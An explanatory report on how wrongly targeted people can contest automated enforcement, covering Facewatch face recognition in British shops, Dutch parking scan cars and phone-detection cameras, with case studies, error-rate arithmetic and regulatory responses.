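Shops use face recognition to identify people they want to keep out, whereas apartment buildings use it to let people in. A mistake can lead staff to order an innocent customer to leave in front of everyone else. That customer never enrolled in the system, so they have no key or fob to use instead.

The best-documented British cases involve Facewatch, a London company. More than 125 retailers, with thousands of stores between them, use its live face recognition system, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches*. Asian Trader (2026) reports that Facewatch issued 252,943 alerts in 2024, 516,739 in 2025, and an average of 1,643 a day in the first half of 2026.

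### From a report to an order to leave

The process starts when someone at a subscribing shop uploads a picture of a person and the reason for suspecting them. Facewatch calls this person a "subject of interest". According to its *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, it accepts the entry only if there are reasonable grounds to suspect an unlawful act. Big Brother Watch (2025), a privacy campaign group, points out that the person need not have been investigated or convicted. The shopper has usually left the shop by then, so they notice nothing.

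In 2022 Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, told Biometric Update that the company kept images for a year after the last offence and shared them with other subscribers within 8 miles in London, or up to 46 miles in rural areas. Those distances correspond to areas of about 200 and more than 6,600 square miles. Someone accused in one shop can therefore be stopped in another that they have never visited, by staff who weren't there when the alleged offence took place.

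A camera at the entrance films everyone who comes in. The software turns each face into a template, as a face-recognition apartment lock does, and compares it with the templates on the watchlist. Shoppers may notice the camera or the sign that Facewatch requires subscribers to put up, but they can't tell from either whether they are on the list. Sainsbury's, the UK's second-largest supermarket chain, says it immediately deletes images of shoppers who don't match, according to Retail Systems' *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition rollout to 200 supermarkets*.

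If a face scores above the similarity threshold, a second algorithm checks the match and then a person reviews it. The shopper can't see any of this either. Fisher said in 2026 that the system delivers alerts within four seconds. If that includes the human review, the reviewer has barely enough time to look at two photos. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, says in *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance* that human input has to be active and meaningfully influence the outcome.

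Sainsbury's says that trained staff also review every alert before they act on it. Staff then have to find the person, who may be several aisles away by now, by comparing the alert with the customers in the shop. This is a second round of face recognition, done by eye, and the software's accuracy doesn't measure how often staff get it right. The first thing the shopper notices is an employee telling them to leave. They can't see the picture, the alleged offence or the name of the shop that reported it.

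### Three shoppers

On 27 January 2026, staff at the Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London, told Warren Rajah to leave and took his shopping. When he asked why, they reportedly pointed to a sign about face recognition. The Independent's *Sainsbury's shopper felt like a 'criminal' after facial recognition error* reports that a person on the watchlist was in the store at the same time and that staff approached the wrong man, so on the companies' account the error was made by staff and not by the software or the watchlist.

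When Rajah contacted Facewatch, he had to send a copy of his passport and a photo of himself before it would tell him that he wasn't in its database. Facewatch says it deletes such data once people have proved who they are. Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition* reports that the company then sent him back to the supermarket. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher.

On 29 April 2025, an employee at a B&M discount store in Cardiff stopped Byron Long and said in front of other customers that he was a thief and had to leave. He had supposedly stolen £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit, Shipton (2025) reports in *Shopper falsely accused following misuse of facial recognition technology*. Long denied it, and the store's CCTV showed that he had paid.

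The software had recognised Long correctly, but the watchlist entry was wrong. Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* attributes the case to human error. Long could offer only his word. The shop held the recording that cleared him, and anyone who had watched it before uploading the entry could have prevented the accusation. Long rejected B&M's offer of a £25 voucher and complained to the ICO, which opened an investigation into B&M in February 2026, according to Shipton's *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* (2026).

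Ian Clayton was also wrongly on the watchlist. Staff told him to leave a Home Bargains store in Chester after the system linked him to a theft he said had nothing to do with him. In the BBC's *'I was wrongly labelled a thief after face scan'*, Facewatch confirms that he should not have been on the system and says it has permanently removed his image and the record.

How Clayton cleared his name is less well documented. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), he rang the number on a Facewatch poster and reached a recording that told him to send an email. He learned what the record contained only by making a subject access request, a formal demand for the personal data an organisation holds about someone. Deleting a false record is the right remedy, but it doesn't reveal who made the entry or whether that person has made others.

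More cases have followed. In August 2026 Sainsbury's removed Matt Arnold from a store in Dulwich, south London, and told him to contact Facewatch, which confirmed the next day that his removal was a mistake. He gave his £150 voucher to a food bank, and Sainsbury's stopped using the system at that store, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury's pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*. TechRadar's *'Shaking from head to toe'* describes a woman who was told to leave a Budgens and accused of stealing "loads of meat" the week before, although she and her husband hadn't been there for months.

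In the year to May 2026, Big Brother Watch was in contact with 21 people whom it considers innocent and wrongly flagged. There are probably more, because others may not have known whom to contact or may have been too embarrassed to try. In a post on a *Guardian* report (2026), Big Brother Watch also highlighted a former security guard's statement that shops had listed some people for "malicious reasons", though one guard's account can't show how common this is.

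### What "human error" leaves open

The companies attributed the mistakes involving Rajah, Long and Arnold to human error. If they are right, the algorithm did not confuse two faces. But that explanation doesn't identify who made the mistakes, who employed and trained them, or who designed a process in which one mistake was enough to get a customer thrown out.

The employee who reported Long could have checked the CCTV first. Facewatch could have asked for better evidence before accepting the entry. The employee who stopped him could have listened to his denial and looked at the recording before telling him to leave. A manager could have made any of these checks compulsory. Calling the outcome human error draws attention to one employee, although the others also had a chance to prevent it.

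Facewatch's statements differ on who is responsible for the data. Data protection law places most duties on the "data controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A Facewatch page for subscribers says that shops are controllers when they enter and use their data, while Facewatch is the controller for the services in the system. In July 2026, however, the company said it held "sole Data Controller responsibility" across its network, Asian Trader reported. Long would have good reason to blame B&M for the false entry under the first arrangement, but Facewatch under the second.

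Rajah's case fits neither description well, because Facewatch held no data about him and the mistake happened on the shop floor. Sainsbury's is the obvious organisation to answer for it, because it chose the system and decided what staff should do after an alert. Employees who have to pick out a stranger from a photo will sometimes get it wrong, and a retailer can plan for that. Yet staff pointed Rajah to a sign, and he ended up dealing first with Facewatch, the supplier, which had no control over the store's employees.

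Accuracy figures for the software don't count a wrong label as an error. Long's alert was a correct match, since the face at the door belonged to the man on the watchlist, and Clayton's seems to have been one too. A test of the software would count both as successes. A company could therefore report near-perfect accuracy even if shops removed innocent people every week.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

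The software will sometimes mistake one face for another, although none of these three cases shows it doing so. Even a very low error rate can produce more false alerts than true ones.

A chain with one million visits would get 100 false alerts if its software raised one per 10,000 visits. If people on the watchlist made 50 of those visits and the software detected them 90% of the time, it would also raise 45 correct alerts. About 69% of the 145 alerts would then be false, and an employee who treated every alert as proof would accuse the wrong person more than twice as often as the right one.

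False alerts outnumber true ones because almost everyone who walks in is not on the list, not because the software is unusually bad. It raises no false alert on 99.99% of visits. If listed people made 5,000 of the visits instead of 50, the software would raise 4,500 correct alerts, and only about 2% of all alerts would be wrong. Alerts would therefore be far more reliable in a store with many repeat offenders than in one with few, even if both used the same cameras.

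Sainsbury's says on its website that the system has a "99.98 per cent accuracy rate", which could mean very different things. If 99.98% of *visits* pass without a false alert, there are 200 false alerts per million visits. With the 45 correct alerts in the example above, about 82% of alerts would be wrong. If 99.98% of *alerts* are correct, only about 103 of the 516,739 alerts in 2025 were wrong. A shopper whom a guard has just stopped would want to know which meaning the retailer intends and who decided which alerts were correct.

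Reviewers can reduce the share of alerts that are wrong. If they dismissed 90 of the 100 false alerts and none of the 45 correct ones, 10 of the remaining 55 would be wrong, or 18%. A longer watchlist creates more chances for a false match, as a longer list of residents does at an apartment door. Doubling the list might double both the false alerts, to 200, and the visits by listed people, to 100. The share of wrong alerts before review would still be 69%, but twice as many people would be wrongly flagged.

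The errors described so far occur when the system mistakes one person for another. Shops can also wrongly add someone to a watchlist, and a better algorithm makes this separate problem worse in one respect, because it recognises that person more reliably.

### The retailers' case

Theft and violence are serious problems for shops. The British Retail Consortium, a trade association, estimates that there are almost 5.5 million thefts and 43,000 incidents of violence against staff a year (ICO, *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime*, 2026). An employee who has been threatened by a customer has good reason to want to know when that person walks in again. A face recognition alert can help even if nobody is ejected, for example by giving a lone cashier time to call a colleague.

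Sainsbury's began a trial of face recognition in two stores in September 2025. It reports in *Purpose in action* that theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46% and that 92% of offenders did not return. The company extended the system to five more London stores, was using it in over 55 stores by July 2026 and planned to reach up to 200 by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026).

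A fall of 46% would matter a great deal to the people who work in those stores, but the figure is hard to interpret without comparing it with similar stores that had no cameras. If Sainsbury's chose the two stores after an unusually bad period, incidents would probably have fallen to some extent anyway. Some offenders may also have moved to nearby shops, which would help Sainsbury's but not its neighbours. Two stores are too few to rule out either explanation.

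The 92% has another weakness. If the retailer relies on the cameras to tell whether someone has come back, the figure can show that people on the watchlist rarely trigger another alert, but not that offenders have stopped coming. An offender whom the software misses counts as having stayed away, and so does an innocent person on the list who is too humiliated to return.

According to Asian Trader, Facewatch argues that central control is a safeguard because acting as sole controller lets it share alerts proportionately and provides clear governance. The argument has some merit, because one company with consistent rules can be easier to supervise than 125 retailers with their own lists. But central control also means that a single false entry can affect someone in many shops.

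Big Brother Watch opposes face recognition in shops altogether, not only its mistakes. When Sainsbury's paused the cameras in Dulwich, the group's director, Silkie Carlo, called such errors "inevitable" for a retailer that indiscriminately checks hundreds of thousands of people, according to Big Brother Watch's post on a BBC report (2026). The arithmetic supports her, at least for false matches. But it doesn't show whether fewer assaults on staff would justify some wrongful removals, which also depends on how quickly a shop corrects its mistakes and what it does for the people it has wronged.

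Face recognition was still spreading in late 2026. On 30 November, Big Brother Watch's note on a *Daily Mail* report (2026) described plans by Tesco, another supermarket chain, to adopt it in 3,000 stores. Tesco's version is retrospective, so it searches recorded images instead of raising an alert as someone walks in. This avoids hasty confrontations at the door and leaves time to check a match. But Rajah, Long and Clayton found out that something was wrong when they were confronted. Without a confrontation, a mistaken match could stay on file longer before the person hears of it.

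Facewatch plans to alert the police within about four seconds when the most serious offenders enter a shop. Stan (2026) reports in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* that civil liberties groups called this a "dangerous escalation". By late October the company was testing Facewatch Live, a free platform where retailers can document incidents, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch*. If a false entry like Long's led to a police alert, the shopper would have to explain himself to an officer, and a voucher would be even less adequate as a remedy.

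### Breaches, but no enforcement

In February 2022, well before most of these cases, the ICO told Facewatch that its use of personal data failed to balance its own interests and those of its subscribers against people's rights and freedoms. The ICO's closing letter of March 2023 (ICO, 2023) lists the provisions it had told Facewatch were breached. They concern fairness and transparency, the purposes and legal basis for using data, how long Facewatch kept it, the special rules for biometric data and criminal allegations, and the rights of children.

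In the same letter, the ICO closed the case without regulatory action. It accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate interest and that the law allows companies to use biometric data for this purpose. Bonner (2023), the ICO's deputy commissioner for regulatory supervision, wrote that Facewatch had agreed to focus on repeat offenders and people who commit significant offences. Facewatch had also appointed a data protection officer and taken steps to keep vulnerable people off the watchlist.

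These changes narrow who shops should list. They do less for people who have never committed an offence, because a limit to repeat offenders protects them only if somebody checks the alleged offences. Long was wrongly listed two years later.

Bonner warned that the decision did not "give a green light to the blanket use of this technology", and in May 2023 the ICO added that the decision was not a blanket approval of Facewatch. According to Big Brother Watch, Facewatch still used the decision in its advertising, with the ICO's logo, until the ICO asked it to remove the logo and revise its statement. A shopper who saw the advertisement could easily have concluded that complaining was pointless.

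The ICO also said in its letter that it would revisit the matter, and might consider enforcement, if people reported further incidents involving Facewatch. An individual complaint can therefore matter to more people than the person who makes it. B&M offered Long £25, but his complaint also preceded a formal investigation that could affect other customers. Someone who leaves a shop without knowing which system was involved can't contribute to this oversight.

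After Rajah's removal, the ICO told retailers to consider the risk of misidentification carefully and to have robust procedures for keeping information accurate. In July 2026 it published advice for small retailers and said that face recognition in public places has to meet "a high bar". *Personal Data and Preventing Crime*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, says a business must consider whether the technology is necessary and whether something less intrusive would work. These requirements could discourage some shops from buying it. A rule about checking the evidence behind each watchlist entry would be more useful to people already on a list.

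### Rite Aid

American regulators were stricter with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement that banned the company for five years from using face recognition for surveillance.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them poor-quality, and that the system produced thousands of false matches. It sometimes matched customers with people Rite Aid had listed for incidents thousands of miles away. Employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave and called the police. False alerts were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. According to the complaint, Rite Aid didn't tell customers about the system and discouraged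 staff from mentioning it.

Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations about face recognition but settled, Progressive Grocer reported, so no court tested them at trial. The technology was also older than anything Facewatch uses now, and British shops do put up signs. The American case is therefore weak evidence about how often the British software makes mistakes, but it is more useful for its treatment of responsibility.

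Rite Aid had hired two companies to help create the database, and its own employees carried out the searches and removals. The FTC still blamed Rite Aid, and counted the employees' mistakes as part of its case against the company. It accused the retailer of failing to test the software, keep out bad images, track false matches or train staff properly. When Rite Aid switched to a system that let employees report a bad match, it told them to do so but didn't make sure that they did.

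Besides the ban, the order the FTC announced sets rules for Rite Aid's use of automated biometric security systems in general. The company must display clear and conspicuous notices in its stores. It must notify people when it adds their biometric information to a database used with such a system, and again when it acts against them because of a result. It must also investigate complaints and answer them in writing, and stop using the system if it can't control the risks to customers.

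A notice at the time of listing would have helped Long most. He could have asked B&M to check the CCTV before his next visit, while the recording still existed, instead of defending himself in front of other customers. But a shop often has only an image of someone's face, with no name or address to send a notice to. Staff could then hand the person a written notice the next time they came in, and let them answer the allegation before anyone told them to leave. This would be suitable for someone accused of a disputed £75 theft, but not for someone with a history of attacking staff.

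Rajah would have benefited more from a written notice when staff removed him. If it had said that Sainsbury's was acting on a face recognition alert and given a contact at Sainsbury's, he would not have had to go through Facewatch. The retailer also has the duty to answer complaints in writing, whichever company supplies the software, and a recorded message telling Clayton to send an email wouldn't satisfy that duty.

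Rite Aid investigates complaints about its own conduct, and the complaints duty doesn't by itself entitle a customer who disagrees with the written answer to an independent review. The FTC's announcement doesn't mention compensation for people whom employees wrongly accused. Because the five-year ban comes first, the settlement can't yet provide evidence of how well such notices would work in a shop that still uses face recognition.

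## Parking scan cars in Dutch cities

In at least 40 Dutch municipalities, a passing car with cameras can check a parked vehicle and trigger a fine of about €80. Unlike the wrongly accused shoppers in Britain, the owner gets a written decision and an official procedure for objecting to it. But the letter may arrive days after the scan, and it rarely mentions the scan car.

The national figures on these fines come from *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a study by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Nine municipalities that use scan cars answered the authority's questions, and it interviewed suppliers and ombudsmen.

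### From number plate to letter

An enforcement officer drives the scan car through a paid-parking area, using paddles on the steering wheel to switch the cameras off to avoid photographing oncoming traffic. Software reads each parked car's number plate and looks it up in a national register of parking payments and permits. If the register shows a right to park, the system deletes the photos at once. Otherwise it sends them, with the plate number, to the city or its parking contractor. One supplier says a scan car can check 1,200 vehicles an hour.

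A person then decides whether to impose the fine. Four of the nine municipalities did this entirely from a desk, three sent an officer to the spot when the photos left doubt, and two always sent one. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes the process in Amsterdam, where the driver has five minutes after the scan to pay. After that, an inspector looks at four photos for signs of an exception, such as someone unloading, and can send a colleague on a motor scooter. If the inspector finds no exception, the city's tax office looks up the owner and sends the fine.

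### What the photos leave out

The software reads number plates very accurately. Most problems arise because a plate and a few photos can't show everything that matters. While a courier carries a parcel upstairs, the van looks just like one whose driver hasn't paid. An officer on foot could walk around the van and see that someone is unloading it. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this kind of fact the strongest ground for reversing a decision, but by the time the letter arrives, the courier may not remember the stop, let alone have proof of it.

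Disabled people have a similar problem. Their parking card belongs to a person, not a car, and is a piece of paper behind the windscreen that an inspector at a desk may not be able to see in the photos. Since 2024, card holders have been able to link their card to up to three number plates in an app. This helps people who always travel in the same cars, but is less useful to those who get lifts from many different people or can't use the national digital login that the app requires.

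The software sometimes misreads a plate, for example because it is dented. The letter then goes to someone whose car was never in that street. One supplier gives inspectors the colour and make registered for the plate, so they can notice when the car in the photo doesn't match.

Permits cause another kind of dispute. In September 2025, a man in Zwolle with two cars and a resident's permit was fined €81 on two consecutive days because the permit wasn't active for the car that the scan car had found. The court said permit holders must activate the right plate themselves, according to Gemeente.nu's *Vergunninghouder moet zelf juiste kenteken activeren* (2026). A letter about the first fine could hardly have reached him in time to prevent the second.

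In Groningen, a business can link up to five number plates to one parking permit but has to select in an app which vehicle is using it. The VVD, a liberal party, complained that selecting the vehicle takes several minutes and that some businesses have to do it several times a day, according to OOG Groningen's *VVD hekelt ‘vinkjesboete’ voor ondernemers* (2026). The fine for forgetting is €82. The city refused to change the system, saying that businesses often got these fines because they had chosen not to buy more permits, according to OOG Groningen's *Geen actie uit Stadhuis tegen ‘vinkjesboete’* (2026).

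The city's rule makes some sense, since a business that could park five vans on one permit would have little reason to buy a second. But a baker with two vans who forgets to switch the registered plate looks the same in the register as a firm avoiding the cost of a permit. An objection won't help the baker much, because the register is correct and the dispute is about the rule.

### How many fines are wrong?

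The authority's estimates for the whole country are very large:

| Per year | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Scans | 250–375 million |
| Fines | 3–5 million |
| Objections | 500,000–750,000 |
| Objections upheld | 300,000–450,000 |

Except for the figure for scans, these figures are projections from the nine municipalities to the 40 largest, based on population. They are uncertain because use varies a lot between cities. In two of the biggest cities, the number of fines in a year equalled 55% and 80% of the population, while in five smaller ones it ranged from 5% to about 40%.

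Cities cancel about 10% of all fines after an objection. The authority expects the true share of unjustified fines to be higher, because some people pay without objecting. In its example, 1,000 scans lead on average to 11 fines, two objections and one cancelled fine. The authority assumes that one more of the 11 fines is wrong but that nobody disputes it.

On those numbers, two of the 11 fines, or 18%, would be wrong, even though a city could call the process 99.8% accurate because it makes a mistake in only two out of 1,000 scans. The authority gives 15%, which fits its other estimate of one fine per 75 scans. The supermarket's claim of 99.98% accuracy was ambiguous for the same reason. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advises cities to track the share of fines that are wrong, since that is what matters to the people fined.

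The undisputed wrong fine in this example is an assumption. A city could measure how many such fines there are only by investigating a sample of undisputed fines. The number of upheld objections is also an imperfect measure, because some municipalities included fines they had cancelled for other reasons. The DutchNews headline *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) attributes the errors to the technology, but a person approved every one of these fines.

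It is also unclear whether scan cars have made fines less reliable. The study concludes that they have sharply increased the share of wrong fines, but according to an earlier chapter, the data can't support a comparison with enforcement without scan cars. The total number of wrong fines has probably risen, because a scan car checks many more vehicles than an officer on foot.

Objections succeed far more often in some cities than in others. According to older figures that the broadcaster NOS collected and LINDA.nl reported, Utrecht and Rotterdam upheld 75% of objections, Amsterdam 66% and The Hague 37%. The Hague may have imposed fewer doubtful fines, or it may have been stricter with people who objected.

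Some objections also waste a city's time. A driver's legal adviser objected to a parking fine from Haarlem by writing to the city of Almere, and a court thought this was probably a deliberate attempt to complicate the case, according to Gemeente.nu's *Bezwaar tegen parkeerboete bewust naar verkeerde gemeente gestuurd* (2026). One case is little evidence about the rest, though, and cities themselves accept that more than half of objections are justified.

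### Fined again before the first letter arrives

Officers on foot used to leave parking tickets under the windscreen wiper, where drivers found them the same day. Scan cars check the same street more often, but fines now arrive by post or through an online government mailbox, so a driver can get several for one mistake before learning of the first. One person told the city about a new number plate, but the city didn't save the change properly. The car soon got nine wrong fines and a wheel clamp, and its owner had to object to each fine.

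Some cities limit repeated fines with what the authority calls a circuit breaker, an automatic stop after a set number of fines. One large city allows three fines in two weeks before somebody has to investigate. Another allows five a day, so a driver could get 15 in less than three days. One smaller municipality had no limit and said it was up to the driver to get in touch.

In January 2025, seven of the nine municipalities still expected people who objected to a parking fine to pay it while they waited for an answer, though a few changed this later that year. Some gave them only 14 days to pay, compared with eight weeks for a traffic fine. This is because Dutch law treats a parking fine as a tax the driver should already have paid. When parliament debated the time limit in 1989, the original bill allowed only ten days. Some members objected that an inspection often leads to a difference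 of opinion, and that people need time to write a reasoned objection.

One large city can clamp a car that has more than five unpaid fines. The owner then has 24 hours to pay all the fines plus €158 for the clamp. If the owner doesn't, the city tows the car and charges another €461. The authority calculates that five fines in one day could in theory grow to about €1,000 within three weeks.

None of the nine municipalities mentioned the scan car in the letter, and only one told people they could see the photos if they objected. In two of the nine, an officer had imposed the fine on the spot. Someone fined for parking on a street they have never visited would struggle to guess that a camera had misread a dented plate. Amsterdam does better on its objections website, where drivers can see the photos. They have six weeks to object.

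Six of the nine had also outsourced the handling of objections. The city remains legally responsible, but the company that decides on an objection may be the one that imposed the fine.

National politicians have left the problem to the cities. On 9 April 2026, a member of parliament asked the government whether half a million wrong fines a year pointed to a structural problem (Schilder (2026), *Vragen van het lid Schilder*). Officials advised the interior minister to answer that scan cars were a local matter that the cabinet should not judge (Ministerie van BZK (2026), *beantwoording Kamervragen over inzet scanauto's door gemeenten*). The minister then declined to reprimand municipalities, according to Gemeente.nu (2026, *(Onterechte) parkeerboetes door scanauto’s zijn primair verantwoordelijkheid van gemeenten*).

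### Designing for disputes

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have been studying how a city could build such a system so that people can dispute it. In *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues reviewed papers published between 2016 and 2021 and drew from them five features a contestable system should have. The last column of the table below applies each feature to a scan car.

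| Feature | Who uses it | Example for a scan car |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Developers build them to limit the system and its staff | No second fine until the owner has had time to read the first |
| Interactive control | Staff, and sometimes the affected person | A driver reports that they are unloading before anyone decides on a fine |
| Explanations | The affected person | The letter names the scan car and includes the photos |
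| Requests for human review | The affected person or a representative | An objection reaches someone who can cancel the fine |
| Tools for scrutiny | Affected people and outside groups | The city publishes fines and upheld objections by street |

The framework also has six development practices. The first is to put safeguards in place before development starts, while the city is still deciding what the system is for. The second is an "agonistic" approach, which lets people with opposing views argue about the data and design while the designers can still change them. The others are quality checks during development, quality checks after the system goes into use, plans for reducing risks, and oversight by outsiders. A poster version of *Contestable AI by Design* assigns the features to the people who would use them and matches the practices to stages of development.

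A driver can use the photos to write a good objection, but the objection can affect only that fine unless somebody checks the quality of the system and treats objections as evidence. Those checks work poorly if drivers can't find out why they were fined and so don't object.

Alfrink and colleagues also draw on the argument that a "human in the loop" is not enough if the affected person can't exchange arguments with that human. By this standard, even a careful inspector who approves fines at a desk doesn't make the system contestable, because the driver needs someone who will respond to what they say.

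The framework synthesizes mostly theoretical papers. A year later, its creators acknowledged that it still lacked validation and examples that designers could readily use.

### A film about rubbish and 17 civil servants

As an example, they made a film of just under two minutes about a camera car in the near future. The car looks for rubbish on the street, not for parked cars. It sends what it finds to a system that decides where the collection trucks go.

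In the film, people feel that the city is spying on them and avoid public places. The software mistakes someone's belongings for rubbish. Trucks go to the wrong places because the model relies on old data, while rubbish piles up elsewhere. Residents then use an explanation of the system, contact the city, discuss the problem with a representative and reach a decision. As a result, the city puts the car's purpose on its bodywork, discards personal data before transmission, has a person check the images and regularly updates the model.

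Alfrink and colleagues showed the film to 17 civil servants in Amsterdam who worked with AI, and interviewed them between May and September 2022. Ten worked in urban innovation and research, and only two in the department that covers traffic, public space and parking. Their views are useful evidence of the obstacles inside a city government, but not of what drivers need.

Representation was one of their concerns. Residents of affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often and so get better service. A camera car that scans every neighbourhood could correct this imbalance, but if the city adjusted the system whenever somebody complained, the same residents could gain too much influence again. Several civil servants also pointed out that people may not know that software played a part in a decision. Some people had false ideas about the software, such as that the parking cars recorded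 the faces of passers-by.

They also worried about how contestability would fit with democracy. Many thought the choice to use such a system, and the details of how it carries out policy, should be political and open to debate in the city council. When a new council changes a policy, nobody routinely updates the software that implements the old one. They thought the existing process of complaints, objections and appeals should work for automated decisions too, but some found it stressful for people because it makes them feel like offenders.

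The third concern was whether the city could cope. People with a parking problem tend to go to their district office, which has to pass the question on to parking enforcement. Parking enforcement may then have to send someone to the street. Contracts with suppliers typically last three years, so the city may have to wait for the next one to add a requirement. Talking to everyone who objects would take a lot of staff time. One civil servant compared this with freedom of information requests, on which colleagues were already two years behind.

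### Ten designs on paper

For a follow-up paper, *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) held five workshops with a total of 18 practitioners. They gave participants an infographic that presents public AI as an arena in which citizens and officials can openly oppose each other. They asked participants to redesign an existing public system to make its decisions easier to dispute.

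*Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024) describes a pilot system in Amsterdam that estimated how likely it was that a reported home was an illegal holiday rental. The workshops produced ten concept designs, which combined ways of contesting decisions already in the guidance with some new ones. This suggests that designers can use the infographic to come up with ideas.

The framework, the film and the ten concepts are designs, and the interviews record opinions. None of these studies tested whether a redesigned procedure corrects more wrong fines or corrects them sooner. The participants were officials and professionals, not drivers contesting fines.

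The research continues, and Alfrink presented it at a data protection authority seminar in March 2026, according to his blog (Leapfroglog, in *Designing AI for Autonomy as a Political Project*). Some cities have adopted measures that resemble parts of the framework, such as circuit breakers and pausing payment during an objection, though the framework didn't necessarily prompt them. Comparing wrong fines and successful objections before and after such a change would provide much better evidence than another workshop.

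### From one fine to the rule behind it

Suppose scan cars fine 200 parents a year who stopped only to take a child to the door of a nursery. Forty object, and the city upholds every objection. Those 40 parents have had a fair hearing, but the other 160 have paid fines they could have had cancelled, and next year the cars will fine another 200. If someone notices that the 40 successful objections were about fines on the same street, the city could have an officer check there in person before it fines anyone at drop-off time, which would also help parents who never object.

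Alfrink and colleagues distinguish five "loops" through which people could influence a public system. In the first, a person disputes a decision made about them. In the second and third, citizens help develop the software and make the policy behind it. The fourth and fifth use the accumulated record of decisions and appeals to inform the developers or policy-makers of patterns like the one at the nursery. Alfrink and colleagues found that Amsterdam concentrated on the first two loops.

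Amsterdam's parking system has changed in this way at least once. Alfrink writes that the need to exempt some drivers became clear only after the city had started using scan cars. The city then added the website with the photos and a human check before each fine. He doesn't say whether objections from drivers led to these changes.

Elsewhere, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that some errors had recurred in the same form for several years, although people kept objecting to them. It recommends that cities make learning from complaints a fixed part of the process. One of the Amsterdam civil servants said similarly that if ten people make the same complaint, somebody should look into it. But the city's system for reporting software faults accepted reports only from city staff, so the public had to rely on them to pass on any faults it noticed.

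Objections are also a biased guide to where the errors are. One street might have 40 wrong fines and 20 objections, while another has 100 wrong fines and five objections because fewer of its residents read Dutch well or know they can object. A city that relies only on objections would fix the first street and overlook the second. Checking a random sample of undisputed fines on both streets would reveal the difference. The city would have to ask the drivers what they were doing, since the photos may not show why a fine was wrong.

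Other disputes are about what the city should use scan cars for. During the pandemic, police in Rotterdam used them to check whether people were keeping 1.5 metres apart, and were reprimanded in December 2022 for violating privacy law, according to TU Delft's *Contestable AI gives citizens more control over smart technology*. An objection to a parking fine would never have raised that issue. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people therefore need ways to collectively contest decisions that don't serve the public interest.

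A city council can be one such route. OOG Groningen's *Gemeente scheldt parkeerboetes in centrum Haren kwijt na onduidelijkheid* (2026) reports that in November 2026, after questions from a councillor, Groningen's alderman for traffic announced that the city would cancel recent parking fines in the centre of Haren because its new parking rules had caused too much confusion. Cancelling them could help people who would never have objected on their own, whether or not a scan car issued the fines. But unless the city also makes the rules clearer, drivers in Haren could soon get the same fines again.

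## Cameras that detect drivers' phones, and the people who check their images

Disputes over cameras that detect drivers' phones are usually about whether the photo, taken through the windscreen of a moving car, shows the driver holding a phone, whereas most disputes over parking scan cars, which only have to read number plates, are about facts the photos leave out. Authorities that use phone-detection cameras say that people check every suspicious image before anyone is fined.

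Dutch drivers may not hold a phone, tablet or music player while the vehicle is moving, or wedge a phone between shoulder and ear, according to the Government of the Netherlands. Police and cameras caught 248,020 drivers and cyclists in 2025, 80,000 more than the year before, according to DutchNews.nl's *Many more are caught using phone in traffic thanks to camera* (2026). A new type of camera caught about 73,000 of them. The prosecution service had bought 50 of these cameras, which can run day and night, according to DutchNews.nl's *Smart camera can tell you’re using your phone while driving* (2025). The police have their own system, MONOcam, which all their traffic units had by July 2021.

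### From the overpass to the letter

*Values?* (Donatz-Fest, 2024) describes how MONOcam works. An officer puts the camera on an overpass and connects it by cable to a laptop in a police van. The camera takes eight photos a second. Five deep-learning models (programs trained on many example images) find the windscreen, read the number plate and look for a phone in the driver's hand. The software lists suspected offences and deletes the other photos.

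The officer opens each item on the list and sees the driver, the plate, and the software's reading of the plate number. Rejecting the item deletes it. If the officer confirms it, a colleague checks it and can still reject it. If both confirm it, the first officer completes a police report that the software has mostly filled in and sends it to the Central Judicial Collection Agency, which handles the fine.

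Drivers usually don't learn that the camera has flagged them until the letter arrives. Some notice the camera, and a few point at it or raise a middle finger, but they can't tell whether it has flagged them. The police publish logs of their checks. Politie's *Geleidelijst MonoCam* (2024) lists a camera running in Eindhoven from 15:00 to 17:45 on 25 April 2024. A driver could use the log to confirm that there was a check, but not to find out what the camera recorded.

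Because nobody stops the car, the letter goes to the registered keeper, who may not have been driving. The Dutch prosecution service's replies to speeding appeals include a standard paragraph for people who complain that an officer could have stopped them (Openbaar Ministerie, 2023).

Someone who disputes a traffic fine appeals first to the public prosecutor and can then go to court. In one speeding case, Rechtspraak's *ECLI:NL:RBNNE:2025:252* (2025), the prosecutor cancelled the fine 12 weeks after the appeal. In another, Rechtspraak's *ECLI:NL:RBNNE:2024:5154* (2024), the judge found the fine justified but cut it from €100 to €75 because the person had appealed without a lawyer and never got the chance to ask for a hearing. One MONOcam officer told Donatz-Fest that the procedure can take up to a year, and that people often don't pay while they wait, so the fine grows and some end up in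 serious debt.

### What officers did with the safeguards

Between November 2021 and September 2022, Donatz-Fest spent more than 120 hours with 10 of the 11 teams that used MONOcam. She watched officers at work, talked to them informally and recorded three longer interviews. This kind of study can show how reviewers reach their decisions, which official statistics rarely do, but it can't produce an error rate.

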